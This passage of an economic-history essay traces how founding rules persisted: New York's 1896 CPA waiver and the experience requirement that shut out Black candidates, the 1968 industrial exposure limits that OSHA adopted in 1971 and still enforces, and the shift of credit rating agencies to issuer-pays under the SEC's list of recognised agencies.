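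At first the three examiners and the regents, who administered the law, thought that every public accountant should take the examination rather than have it waived, and Romeo and Kyj infer that the Institute agreed. The first examination took place in December 1896, four months before the deadline for waivers, so established accountants had time to sit it. Joseph Hardcastle, a leading member of the Institute, declined a waiver and came top in the examination, but most of his colleagues took the waiver.

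Broaker received certificate number 1. He had helped to prepare the first examination, so he is very unlikely to have earned the certificate by sitting it. In 1897 Broaker and his business partner, Richard Chapman, published *The American accountants' manual* through their own firm. It contained the state board's examination questions with answers and commentary, so candidates could buy the answers to past papers from one of the men who had set them. Broaker also ran a school that prepared people for the examination. The act did not prevent an examiner from selling answers or running such a school.

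An 1898 bill would have reserved one seat each on the examining board for the American Association, the State Society and the National Society of Certified Public Accountants, leaving the Institute with none. It would also have changed the waiver to give a certificate to every accountant who had worked for at least a year before the 1896 act. The original waiver let the regents refuse. The Institute and the State Society campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would certify incompetent clerks and bookkeepers, and defeated it. The objection was reasonable, but many State Society members must have obtained their own certificates after showing little more than a year in practice.

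New York later reopened the waiver. When Scott surveyed the state laws in 1910, New York's clause covered people who had applied before 1 September 1901, more than four years after the original deadline. In a 1960 ruling published by Leagle, a New York court described the waiver as "a short and carefully prescribed period", although it had closed and then reopened.

New York issued few certificates. Christine Ross, the first woman to become a CPA, sat the examination in June 1898 and, according to Showalter, finished among the top three in her group. Her certificate was number 143, dated 27 December 1899. Eight years earlier, the English Institute, whose members had the final say on admission, had turned down Mary Harris Smith. Ross waited eighteen months for her certificate, but the members of a society had no vote on it.

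The Institute of Accounts gained least from the law it had helped write. Its leading members moved to the State Society, and the journals contain no mention of its meetings after 1907. In March 1940 its last two members joined the American Association's successor, the American Institute of Accountants.

### Other states copy the clause

The American Association helped accountants elsewhere get their own laws and, according to EBSCO, presented the New York act as the model. By the mid-1920s every state had a CPA law. Scott's survey lists waivers for existing practitioners in 21 states, on terms that differed considerably.

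| State | Who could skip the examination | Time allowed to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Over 1 year in practice | 1 year, later reopened until September 1901 |
| Maryland | Anyone in practice when the act passed | 1 year |
| California | Over 3 years in practice | 1 year |
| Louisiana | Over 3 years in practice, or 5 years employed as an accountant or bookkeeper | 90 days |
| Missouri | 3 years in practice, or 5 years employed by a reputable firm | 6 months |
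| Montana | 3 years in practice, a high-school education, and competence known personally to the board | 180 days |
| Nebraska | Members of the state accountants' association | None listed |

Twelve of the 21 states required three years in practice, as California did, so New York's single year was relatively lenient. Louisiana admitted bookkeepers who had never served a client of their own, if they swore to the names of their employers for the past five years. New York's certified accountants had campaigned in 1898 to keep such people out. Nebraska gave certificates to members of the state association, a private society, without any further test.

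Many states granted a waiver, but most of the drafters worked from the same model. Because the states' decisions were not independent, they are weak evidence that almost any founders would have written a waiver. The earlier British exemptions are better evidence that some kind of waiver was close to inevitable, though drafters could choose the length of practice required and the deadline.

Maryland's examining board also differed from New York's. The State of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1900* (1900) put two practising lawyers on the board alongside two accountants. After 1900, any new accountant examiner had to hold a certificate, but the lawyers' seats remained. New York's board had to consist entirely of people whom earlier boards had certified, while Maryland's could not.

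Seven of the first nine states had together issued 644 certificates by 1905, largely by waiving the examination, according to Webster's *Some Early Accountancy Examiners*. In those years 46 men served as examiners, and each state held between one and twenty examinations. The founding cohort was therefore small, and many of its members had not passed the examination they expected others to take.

The share of accountants certified by waiver then fell quickly. Previts's *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1900-1925* reports fewer than 250 CPAs at the start of the century and more than 5,000 certificates issued by 1920. Kentucky passed its law in 1916. By 1936, according to the Kentucky Society of Certified Public Accountants, the state had issued 15 certificates by waiver (about one in twelve), 30 to accountants already certified elsewhere and 137 by examination.

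The syllabus lasted longer. New York's first examiners tested theory of accounts, practical accounting, auditing and commercial law. Scott lists the same four subjects for Utah, Virginia and Washington in 1910. In 1917 the American Institute offered the states a standard examination, which only Kansas, New Hampshire and Oregon accepted at first, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Forty-four states used it by 1937, and every jurisdiction did by 1952. As more states shared an examination, accountants certified in one could more easily have their certificates recognised in another, and states had less reason to write their own examinations.

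### The case for the waiver

Webster thought the early states acted properly in issuing most of their certificates by waiver. Section 2 gave New York only about twenty months to find three certified examiners. The regents could not easily have turned to universities either. Previts notes that in 1900 no American college offered a bachelor's degree with a major in accounting.

That is a good argument for certifying three people without an examination, but not for exempting hundreds. Hardcastle and the others who passed in December 1896 could have formed the next board, and Maryland's board managed with lawyers in half its seats.

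The political argument for exempting established accountants is stronger, because few of them would have campaigned for a law under which they might fail a public examination that their own junior clerks passed. Bills to create the title had no obvious supporters apart from accountants, whose associations did the lobbying and paid for it. Even with their help, the New York bill failed in 1895. Reckitt's *The Passage of the Certified Public Accountancy Act of 1903* recounts that the Illinois association sent George Wilkinson to the state capital in 1897 to push a bill already before the legislature, and spent no more than $164.01 on the effort that year. The association tried again at the next legislature, but Illinois had no law until 1903.

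Fairness to accountants already in practice did not require the waiver. Grandfather clauses are usually defended as a way to keep competent people in work, but an accountant who refused the examination or failed it could still have practised, only without the title "CPA", which had not existed the year before. The waiver did win support for the bill, and New York's legislators may well have needed that support.

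### The audit settlement of 1933

Before 1933 no general law required American companies to have their accounts audited. Companies hired auditors because a banker or a partner wanted reassurance, so the company naturally chose the auditor and paid the bill. Investors who relied on an audit had little legal claim against the auditor. Previts describes a 1919 lawsuit in which an investor sued the firm of Lybrand, Ross Brothers and Montgomery for negligence. He had relied on a financial statement certified by the firm when he bought shares, and he lost money. The court held that the accountants owed him no duty because he had no contract with them.

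Federal officials had already considered taking a larger role. In 1917 the first chairman of the Federal Trade Commission proposed standard audit procedures and a national register of public accountants. The register was never created. Instead, the commission, the American Institute and the Federal Reserve issued a guide to preparing balance sheets. About 65,000 copies were sold or given away, and the guide became known as the "accountant's bible".

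The stock-market crash of 1929 reopened the question. In the spring of 1933 the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency held hearings on a bill to regulate the sale of new securities. Arthur H. Carter testified as president of the New York State Society. He was also the senior partner of Haskins & Sells, and Haskins had been the first to lead both organizations. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Carter told the senators that licensed and objective accountants should certify the financial statements in a prospectus, the document that offers shares to the public.

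Some senators wondered whether a government agency should do this work instead, but Carter thought no agency could do it effectively. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the auditors.

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to supply financial statements certified by an independent public or certified accountant, so the auditor did not have to be a CPA. A second act in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and extended the requirement to companies listed on stock exchanges. Both acts left companies to choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that had developed when audits were voluntary.

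Carter's side had a reasonable argument. Private firms already employed trained staff in the main commercial cities, while a federal audit service would have had to hire thousands of people during the Depression, probably from those same firms. Congress also gave investors the right to sue accountants, which the court had refused in 1919. The 1933 act allowed them to sue an accountant who had certified a misleading statement in a company's registration papers, so an auditor tempted to please a client now had to consider what investors might recover in court.

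National bank examinations offered a working alternative. Since the 1860s the federal government had appointed the examiners, and the banks had paid for the inspections without choosing who did them. Accountants knew the system well, and in the early 1890s the Institute of Accounts had discussed how to make the examinations more effective. By 1933 many of the inspected banks had recently failed, so a senator could reasonably have doubted that public appointment produced better inspections. Still, a public body could have chosen each company's auditor from among private firms without employing any auditors itself. Congress left both the choice and the oversight of auditors largely in private hands, and did not create a dedicated overseer until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

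The settlement soon had powerful defenders. Once every listed company had to buy an audit, the firms that sold audits had strong reason to preserve its terms. Government departments also came to value the CPA certificate, and they became allies of the profession when state legislators tried to reopen the waiver.

### Closing the door

In 1935 state legislators introduced eight bills that would have made the CPA certificate easier to get. Some would have waived the examination for everyone or for accountants with enough years in practice. Others would have counted years of practice towards a pass, allowed an oral examination, or repealed the CPA law. The American Institute of Accountants (1936) wrote to the presidents of the state societies about how to stop such bills. Its committee conceded that legislators often believed CPAs were "a monopoly which they jealously guard against intruders".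 The committee enclosed letters supporting high standards from the SEC, the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission and the New York Stock Exchange, among others, and advised the societies to collect similar letters from local banks and chambers of commerce.

The Institute's predecessor had lobbied for a waiver forty years earlier. The Institute's new position in 1936 was defensible, since a profession with established examinations and schools no longer needed a waiver to get started. But the change also suited its members, who gained from keeping the title scarce. Meanwhile, entry requirements ratcheted up. From January 1938, New York required examination candidates to have a college education.

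In 1896, the founders' exemption let accountants in New York substitute a single year in practice for the examination. Under present-day New York law, the examination requirement "may not be waived", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 7404*. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Education Law* states that the state may accept fifteen years in public accountancy, but only in place of the required education and experience.

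### Experience, and who could get it

The 1896 act did not require examination candidates to have any experience. It left the rules to the regents, and in the early twentieth century New York required five years of accounting experience and a high-school education. Many states went further and required candidates to gain their experience in a CPA's firm.

There was a sensible reason for requiring experience. Broaker had made his name in 1893, when the leather merchant Abe Stein & Co. collapsed and he discovered that one lot of 60 bales had travelled back and forth four times before the firm used the warehouse receipts as security for a loan. Accountants don't learn to look for that by studying for a written exam. But a rule requiring experience in a CPA's firm also gives existing CPAs a veto over candidates, because nobody can qualify unless a firm agrees to hire them. The first CPAs to hold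 that veto included many who had never been examined themselves.

The veto was close to absolute for Black candidates. Hammond interviewed dozens of the first Black CPAs for *A White-Collar Profession* (2002). In the Journal of Accountancy's *The struggles and triumphs of the first Black CPAs* (2021), she calls the experience requirement "the number one barrier" they faced. Most of her interviewees had master's degrees in business, often from schools such as Columbia or New York University. Firms that interviewed them for jobs usually said that clients would not tolerate a Black accountant looking at their books.

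Talmadge Tillman had degrees from Indiana and Syracuse universities. A Los Angeles employer offered him a job over the telephone, then withdrew it after seeing him. Tillman marked every CPA firm in the telephone book on a map and walked from one to the next for six weeks until one hired him. A year later, the firm's managing partner came back from the Korean War and dismissed Tillman and a Black secretary by mail because he did not like how it looked to have them in the office. Tillman eventually qualified through a small firm.

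John W. Cromwell Jr. became the first Black CPA in 1921, in New Hampshire. According to a list compiled by the National Society of Black CPAs, the tenth qualified in 1941 and the hundredth in 1965. The United States had about 100,000 CPAs by then, so about one in a thousand was Black, compared with roughly one in ten people in the country.

Black Americans faced other barriers to the profession besides the experience rule. Most historically Black colleges did not teach accounting, because their graduates could not get accounting jobs, and many white universities refused Black students. Several southern states barred Black candidates from the CPA exam or held it in hotels that would not admit them. When Ruth Harris took the exam in Virginia in the early 1960s, the state board could not suggest anywhere near the site for her to stay, and board members kept interrupting her during the timed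 papers to apologise. Black-owned businesses were too small to give many CPAs full-time work, so some Black CPAs had to teach or take government jobs.

Illinois offers the best evidence that the experience requirement had an effect of its own. The state had no such requirement in 1923, when Arthur J. Wilson became its first Black CPA. It later introduced one, and Mary T. Washington met it by working for Wilson. She hired and trained others, some of whom moved hundreds of miles to work for her. Hammond traces more than a quarter of the next hundred Black CPAs to Washington's firm. Of the first hundred Black CPAs in the country, 28 held Illinois licences.

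Chicago's large Black population and its Black-owned businesses must explain some of that lead. But Wilson could qualify without an employer's permission, and Washington's route into the profession depended on him. One certificate issued before the requirement took effect made many later ones possible, much as an early draw does in Arthur's urn. Where the requirement already existed and no firm would hire a Black candidate, no Black candidate could earn a first certificate. Illinois ran a CPA examination without the requirement, so at least part of this exclusion was avoidable.

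The profession was slow to condemn the discrimination that gave the rule this effect. In 1965 Hugh McKee, Alaska's representative on the council of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (the American Institute's new name), proposed a resolution against discrimination, but nobody seconded it. The council passed a similar one in 1969, after the murder of Martin Luther King and while New York officials were investigating the largest accounting firms. Those firms employed 197 Black accountants in 1969 and 700 a year later. The supply had grown, because the number of historically Black colleges offering accounting majors rose from seven to 24 between 1963 and 1968. Even so, the firms could not have more than tripled their number of Black accountants in a year if suitable people had been as scarce as their earlier hiring implied.

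Progress afterwards was slower. Bloomberg Tax's *Black CPAs Are a Rarity, and That's No Coincidence* (2020) cites estimates that fewer than 1% of CPAs were Black. Hammond attributes this partly to the long history of racist hiring and partly to the newer 150-hour rule, which made candidates pay for extra semesters before they could start earning.

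## Industrial hygienists and workplace exposure limits, 1938 to 2026

Industrial hygienists measure the dust and vapours that people breathe at work. Their most durable early work was a list of exposure limits, whereas the accountants' founding rules decided who could join the profession. The hygienists set up a certifying board, the American Board of Industrial Hygiene, only in 1960, fourteen years after the list first appeared. In 1971 the United States government turned the 1968 edition of the list into law. The hygienists have kept revising their own version, but most of the legal limits are still those from 1968.

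### What an exposure limit is

An exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that a worker may breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. Rayon factories, for example, use carbon disulfide, a solvent that can damage the nerves. Its legal limit in the United States is 20 parts per million (ppm), or 20 litres of vapour in a million litres of air.

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the limit. Under OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), the employer calculates a worker's eight-hour average exposure by multiplying each concentration by the hours the worker spent in it, adding the results and dividing by eight. The concentration of carbon disulfide must also stay at or below 30 ppm, except for up to 30 minutes a shift, when it may reach 100 ppm.

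Suppose a worker spends half an hour at 60 ppm cleaning a tank and the other seven and a half hours at 16 ppm. The average for the shift is:

(0.5 × 60 + 7.5 × 16) ÷ 8 = 18.75 ppm

The shift is therefore legal. Setting the limit at 20 is much harder than doing this sum, because the solvent can take years to cause damage, and few researchers have measured both what workers breathed and their later health.

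### A list of 148 numbers

A published limit did not protect workers if employers could ignore it. Ripple (2010) describes a limit for quartz dust that the US Bureau of Mines issued in 1917. A company in West Virginia later ignored the limit while 2,000 men dug a tunnel through almost pure quartz, and more than 400 of them died within two years.

Employers also had a reason to want recognised limits, because workers with dust disease were suing them. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1935 plan in which industrialists called for standards that would "act as a defense against personal injury suits" if a company complied with them.

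In June 1938, 76 people met in Washington to found what became the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). They came from 24 states, three cities, a university and several federal bodies. According to ACGIH, each government agency could at first have only two full members. That rule kept hygienists employed by companies out of full membership. Despite its name, the association was private and had no formal tie to the government.

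A committee on limits started work in 1941 and, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), released its first values that year. The Synergist's *The TLV Journey* says the committee's six members had very little data and, where they had none, relied on the judgement of people in industry. There was also no agreement on what a limit was for. In 1946 the chairman, William Fredrick, described three possibilities: the concentration at which a worker would just escape injury, a fraction of that concentration to leave a margin of safety, or a level low enough to keep the air free of unpleasant but harmless smoke and smells.

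ACGIH adopted its first official list, of 148 limits, the same year. It renamed them threshold limit values in 1956 but did not publish the *Documentation*, a companion volume giving the reasons for each number, until 1962. By the 1980s it defined a limit as a concentration that nearly all workers could breathe day after day "without adverse effect".

### Evidence from the companies

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, read the 1986 *Documentation* for every chemical on the list, just under 600. They looked for limits that relied on unpublished letters, reports or telephone calls from companies, and judged how much this information had mattered for each. They counted 89 substances for which the company information was important and another 15 for which the committee had nothing else, together more than a sixth of the list. They accepted that other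 experts would have classified the substances slightly differently.

They also tried to find the documents. New Jersey's health department had asked ACGIH and the companies for references on 67 substances, and Castleman and Ziem searched old committee files at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body. They found far less than half of the material, and some of the rest had probably never existed on paper. For ethylenimine, which caused cancer in animals, the committee noted that industrial experience had been good. Its only evidence for this was a letter from a doctor at Dow, the only American producer, about a telephone call with a doctor at a German producer.

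The committee had few other sources of data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in industry generally, state inspectors had few staff and little power, and university researchers depended on companies for money and access. Herbert Stokinger, the government toxicologist who chaired the committee, repeatedly asked companies for data and in 1969 called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic". Even uncertain limits may well have protected workers better than having no limits.

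That defence does not apply to the committee's decision to let companies draft limits for their own products. A Dow toxicologist joined as a liaison member in 1970, and a DuPont hygienist followed in 1972. Castleman and Ziem later found that the committee had assigned more than 40 Dow products to one Dow employee, Theodore Torkelson, and about 20 DuPont products to two DuPont employees. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts official who had served on the committee for many years, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above their own plants' targets.

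These appointments came too late to affect the 1968 edition, but earlier members had ties to industry too. Manfred Bowditch, one of the original six, sat on the committee in 1946 and 1947 while trying to fulfil his laboratory's contracts with asbestos companies.

### Did the limits protect workers?

Castleman and Ziem's count does not show that the limits were too high, because a company's private report may be accurate. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested directly whether they were, using studies that the committee itself had cited. They gathered 80 per cent of the human studies listed in the 1976 *Documentation* and excluded any with doubtful measurements or unclear counts of the people affected. They then searched the 1986 edition only for studies that seemed to include people exposed at or below the limit.

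| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemicals with a limit | 488 | 600 |
| Chemicals with usable data on people | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| People exposed at or below the limit | 2,706 | 3,238 |
| People adversely affected | 464 (17%) | 463 (14%) |

For carbon disulfide, which had a limit of 20 ppm in 1976, the committee had cited a study of a plant where long exposures were below 10 ppm. Doctors there found neurological signs in 39 of 100 workers. Roach and Rappaport said only that the solvent may have contributed to these signs.

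The 17 per cent figure is not an estimate of harm across American industry. Most of the groups were small, with a median of about ten people, and many of those affected had sore eyes or throats rather than a disease. Researchers may also have chosen workplaces where people were already complaining. But without one large group, 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl, the share affected in the 1976 data rises to 27 per cent. Either figure is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly everyone.

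Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits tended to match the concentrations measured in the studies. They concluded that the committee had often chosen levels that industry had already achieved. The match alone is weak evidence for this, since factories presumably control the most poisonous substances most tightly anyway. Stokinger provided stronger evidence in 1968, when he praised limits based on industrial experience because they made large safety factors unnecessary and avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

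Committee members defended the list. Stokinger wrote in 1988 that in more than forty years nobody had suffered serious harm at or below a limit. The chairman at the time, Ernest Mastromatteo, said that the limits were based on health evidence, although they might not protect some unusually susceptible people. Stokinger's claim does not address the milder effects. Unusual susceptibility cannot explain the results for irritants, because they affected more than half of the people exposed at or below the 1976 limits (93 of 174).

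ACGIH responded to the criticism by revising the *Documentation*. The edition that began to appear in 1991 cited only published work, but Castleman and Ziem found that for 85 per cent of the substances with entries rewritten that year, nobody had re-examined the limit itself in the previous five years. A new policy on conflicts of interest asked members to raise any concern privately with the chairman. Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011), in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*, view exposure limits more favourably and argue that they have repeatedly proved useful. Even limits that were too high may have been useful if they led employers to clean up air that had been much worse.

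### The 1968 edition becomes law

Congress created OSHA in 1970 and wanted it to have rules to enforce quickly. Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992) explains that OSHA could adopt existing federal standards and those of national consensus bodies as its first standards, without public hearings or comment. The 1968 list qualified because the government already applied it to federal contractors. The limits took effect on 29 May 1971.

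OSHA's first version of the rule referred readers to ACGIH's publication, but that August the agency replaced the reference with its own tables. According to OSHRC's *Senco Products Inc*, a ruling by the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA, most of the limits came from ACGIH's 1968 list. Others, including the 20 ppm limit for carbon disulfide, came from the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body.

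The choice of edition mattered a great deal for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC. In the mid-1960s the committee proposed cutting the limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm, largely because Torkelson and his colleagues at Dow had seen effects in animals at 100 ppm. In 1966 Stokinger discussed the plan in Pittsburgh with 50 company representatives, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. The committee then postponed the change at Torkelson's suggestion, so the 1968 list still gave 500 ppm, which became the legal limit.

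In 1974 investigators revealed that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm that year. The industry met the new limit and soon resumed its growth. Legal limits could therefore change, but each change required a formal rulemaking, with published evidence and public comment, and often led to a court case. OSHA could rarely manage this without the pressure of a scandal. By 1989 it had issued separate standards for only 24 substances. Over roughly the same period, ACGIH lowered 234 limits and added 168, according to Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, a campaigning newsletter.

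The 1968 limits are an unusually clear case of lock-in. They could survive even if nobody thought they were good, because OSHA had adopted hundreds of them at once without a hearing but had to justify every replacement. Manufacturers could also use the limits in court to argue that they had no reason to expect harm from exposures below a recognised limit.

### The update of 1989

In January 1989, OSHA tried to replace the old limits all at once with a rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 existing limits, about half of those in the tables, and set limits for 164 substances that had none. It raised one limit and left 51 unchanged. Most of the new numbers came from ACGIH's 1987 list, so OSHA was again relying on the hygienists just as Castleman and Ziem were questioning how they worked.

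The main chemical manufacturers' association supported the rule, but other industries challenged it in court. So did the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, which thought some of the limits were too weak. On 7 July 1992 a federal appeals court ruled, in an opinion by Judge Fay, that OSHA had not produced enough evidence. The agency could not rely on a general argument and had to show for each of the 428 substances that the old limit left workers at significant risk and that industry could feasibly meet the new one.

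The court struck down the whole rule, including limits that nobody had challenged, which restored the 1971 limits. The AFL-CIO had sued for stronger protection. Its safety director, Margaret Seminario, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but the outcome was extreme. She would have sent only the disputed limits back to OSHA.

The court refused a rehearing, and the government decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. On 23 March 1993 OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits and went back to the old ones. In its notice that June, the agency said that many of the limits it would now enforce were out of date and did not protect workers well enough.

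The evidence that a founding rule outlasted a known better option is rarely this good. OSHA had identified replacements, put them into force and then stated publicly that the old limits were worse. Whether the error was remediable, in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense, depends on how much compliance would have cost industry. Employers had worked under the new limits since 1989, which suggests that many could meet them. But the court found that OSHA had not proved this industry by industry. Some of the 376 stricter limits may have cost more than they were worth, though it is much harder to believe that all of them did.

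### What is in force in 2026

OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) asked the public for ideas on updating the limits, but no general update followed. OSHA (2019) traces the current limits to the 1968 list and says the rulemaking process has hindered attempts to change them. The agency has since left the old tables largely in place. OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* now lists some of its legal limits next to the values that California, NIOSH and ACGIH recommend or enforce, so that employers can see the difference, which is large for carbon disulfide.

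| Year | ACGIH recommendation | Federal legal limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 20 ppm | 20 ppm |
| 1986 | 10 ppm | 20 ppm |
| 2026 | 1 ppm | 20 ppm |

The worker whose exposure averaged 18.75 ppm over a shift was therefore legally exposed to almost nineteen times ACGIH's recommended limit. An employer can choose to follow the lower limit, but has to know about it first. The law is free to read, while ACGIH holds the copyright in its list and sells it.

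ACGIH can change a recommended limit by a decision of its own committee and board. ACGIH (2021) tells the committee to use the best available data and, whenever possible, peer-reviewed research. But a private body may not use this freedom well, and when OSHA did complete a rulemaking on a single substance, its limit sometimes protected workers better than ACGIH's. OSHA cut its limit for vinyl chloride to 1 ppm in 1974, and ACGIH took until 1977 to recommend 5 ppm. In 1987 OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm for benzene, which causes leukaemia, while ACGIH still recommended 10 ppm.

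A government could adopt the list and still revise the limits later. West Germany adopted ACGIH's values in 1955, and its own scientific commission then reviewed them. ACGIH's first list set the limit for dimethyl sulfate vapour at 1 ppm. West Germany cut its limit to 0.01 ppm in 1971, after animal studies found cancer and severe lung damage. ACGIH reduced its own to 0.1 ppm in 1977, but the American legal limit is still 1 ppm.

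American states with their own workplace safety programmes can also set stricter limits than OSHA's. The court's decision did not directly bind them, and some kept the 1989 limits. California is still revising its list, one substance at a time. In November 2026, it proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (2026). The state's standards board estimates that the change would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 in 1,000 to one in 1,000.

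## Credit ratings and pollution audits: who chooses and pays the assessor, 1970 to 2026

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a letter grade from AAA down to D. Credit analysts have no entry examination, so the founders had no need to exempt themselves from one. Their lasting early decisions were about who pays for a rating and which agencies' ratings regulators accept. American companies paid for their own audits from the start, but investors paid for the first bond ratings, and the main agencies switched to charging borrowers in the 1970s. Researchers can therefore compare an agency's grades before and after the switch.

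### From investors to issuers

John Moody published the first ratings of company securities in 1909, in a book that graded most of the railway bonds listed in the United States. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that public information largely explained his grades, and no regulator used them. Even so, when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors demanded a higher yield to hold it. For the next sixty years, rating agencies sold their opinions to investors in printed manuals. Regulators began to rely on ratings in the 1930s. In 1936, according to Carrier Management (2013), the federal Comptroller of the Currency banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade (investment grade is roughly the upper half of the scale).

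In 1970, Moody's started charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, 2011). Economists usually give two reasons for the change. First, photocopiers let one subscriber share a ratings manual with many others. London's marine underwriters had also faced the risk of subscribers sharing their register. Second, the railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in June 1970, leaving investors with unpaid short-term debt. Nervous lenders then wanted reassurance about other borrowers, who became willing to pay for it.

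Neither reason fits the dates perfectly. Offices had been buying photocopiers for a decade by 1970, and Penn Central's failure explains Moody's timing better than S&P's. But the third large agency, Fitch, also switched at about this time, so a common cause is more likely than an accident at one company.

### A list of three

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to let stockbrokers hold less capital against possible losses on highly rated bonds. It counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", so that a new agency could not sell top grades to anyone who wanted one. The SEC recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch without defining the phrase or publishing criteria.

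Later applicants had to ask the SEC's staff for a letter. The staff mainly considered whether large users of ratings already relied on the agency. A new agency could hardly meet that test, because many investors had little use for ratings that regulators ignored. The SEC could instead have published minimum standards and registered any agency that met them, as Congress later told it to do.

The rating agencies got their privilege from a regulator, whereas New York's accountants had to write their own. The regulator was trying to solve a different problem, and it used the existing firms to define what counted as a competent rating agency.

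| Year | Recognised agencies | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3 | The SEC accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
| 2000 | 3 | The SEC had recognised four more, but all had disappeared in mergers |
| 2005 | 5 | The SEC added the Canadian agency DBRS and the insurance specialist A.M. Best |
| 2012 | 9 | Agencies could register under an Act of 2006 |
| 2013 | 10 | The Mexican agency HR Ratings had joined |
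| 2026 | 11 | An SEC notice in June gave this number |

The 2012 figure comes from Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*, and the 2026 figure comes from PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026). SEC Filing Data's *Form NRSRO-CE Filings* lists ten agencies that filed a form with the SEC in late March 2026.

Congress changed the rules twice, each time after a scandal. The first scandal was Enron, an energy company that the large agencies had rated as investment grade until days before its bankruptcy in 2001. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the staff letters with a registration process and a deadline for decisions. Applicants needed three years in business and, in most cases, supporting statements from ten large institutional investors. These requirements still favoured agencies that already had customers, but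 a small firm could now meet them.

In the financial crisis of 2008, many mortgage bonds with top ratings defaulted. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, and required the SEC to examine every recognised rating agency each year. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for brokers at the end of 2013, 38 years after adding them.

The incumbents lost very little market share. Carrier Management cites SEC figures showing that the larger firms' share of all ratings fell from 98.8 per cent at the end of 2007 to 96.5 per cent at the end of 2012. The top three took 94.7 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2012, slightly more than the year before. In more recent SEC figures, quoted in a press release from the small agency Egan-Jones, S&P has 1,055,000 of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's has 670,000, or 82 per cent between them. American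 competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, and they consider a market highly concentrated if the total exceeds 1,800. S&P and Moody's alone bring the total to about 3,500.

These counts include every rating still outstanding, so they favour agencies that rated many bonds years ago. Open Banker, a newsletter that wants more competition, objects to measuring competition this way. It also identifies investors' own rules as a barrier that Congress did not touch. The California public employees' pension fund, the largest in the country, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several investment programmes, and other state pension funds have similar restrictions. Investors either copied the SEC's three names or chose the same three independently, and a change in federal law did not require them to change their rules.

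It is hard to say how much the SEC's list contributed to the big agencies' dominance. Moody's and S&P already led the market in 1975, and investors have good reason to prefer ratings that they can compare across thousands of bonds, so the big agencies might have kept most of their share without the list. Because of the list, hardly any rival could compete on equal terms for three decades, which removed the best chance of finding out.

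Registration also remains a hurdle. On 12 August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones for two more classes of rating, asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that clients had asked for the extra licences and that it expected to be able to address any concerns. The firm can still issue recognised ratings of companies, banks and insurers. In 2013 the SEC had barred it from those two classes for at least 18 months over misstatements in an earlier application, so the 2026 decision is not simply a case of a regulator protecting incumbents.

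### What S&P did when issuers paid

Between 1970 and 1974 Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. In the 2012 version of their study, Jiang and colleagues used Moody's grade for each bond as a benchmark. A recession or a change in the bond market that moved ratings generally should have moved both agencies' grades.

While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, which Jiang and colleagues measured by a higher expected fee or lower credit quality. This makes the result much more convincing, because a general wish to match Moody's should have raised ratings on the other bonds too.

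Still, this is evidence from one change by one agency, half a century ago. The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not that it became less accurate, since its earlier grades may have been too harsh. Issuers who pay may also tell the agency more, which could justify a better grade for some of them. The SEC's capital rule came only a year after S&P's change and made ratings more valuable to issuers just as S&P started charging them. The SEC recognized Moody's too, so using it as the benchmark corrects for some of that problem, but perhaps not all.

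Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings alone would justify. Investors who make that adjustment lose little from an inflated rating, but a regulation tied to ratings applies whether or not they are inflated, so inflation probably did the most damage where the law relied on ratings.

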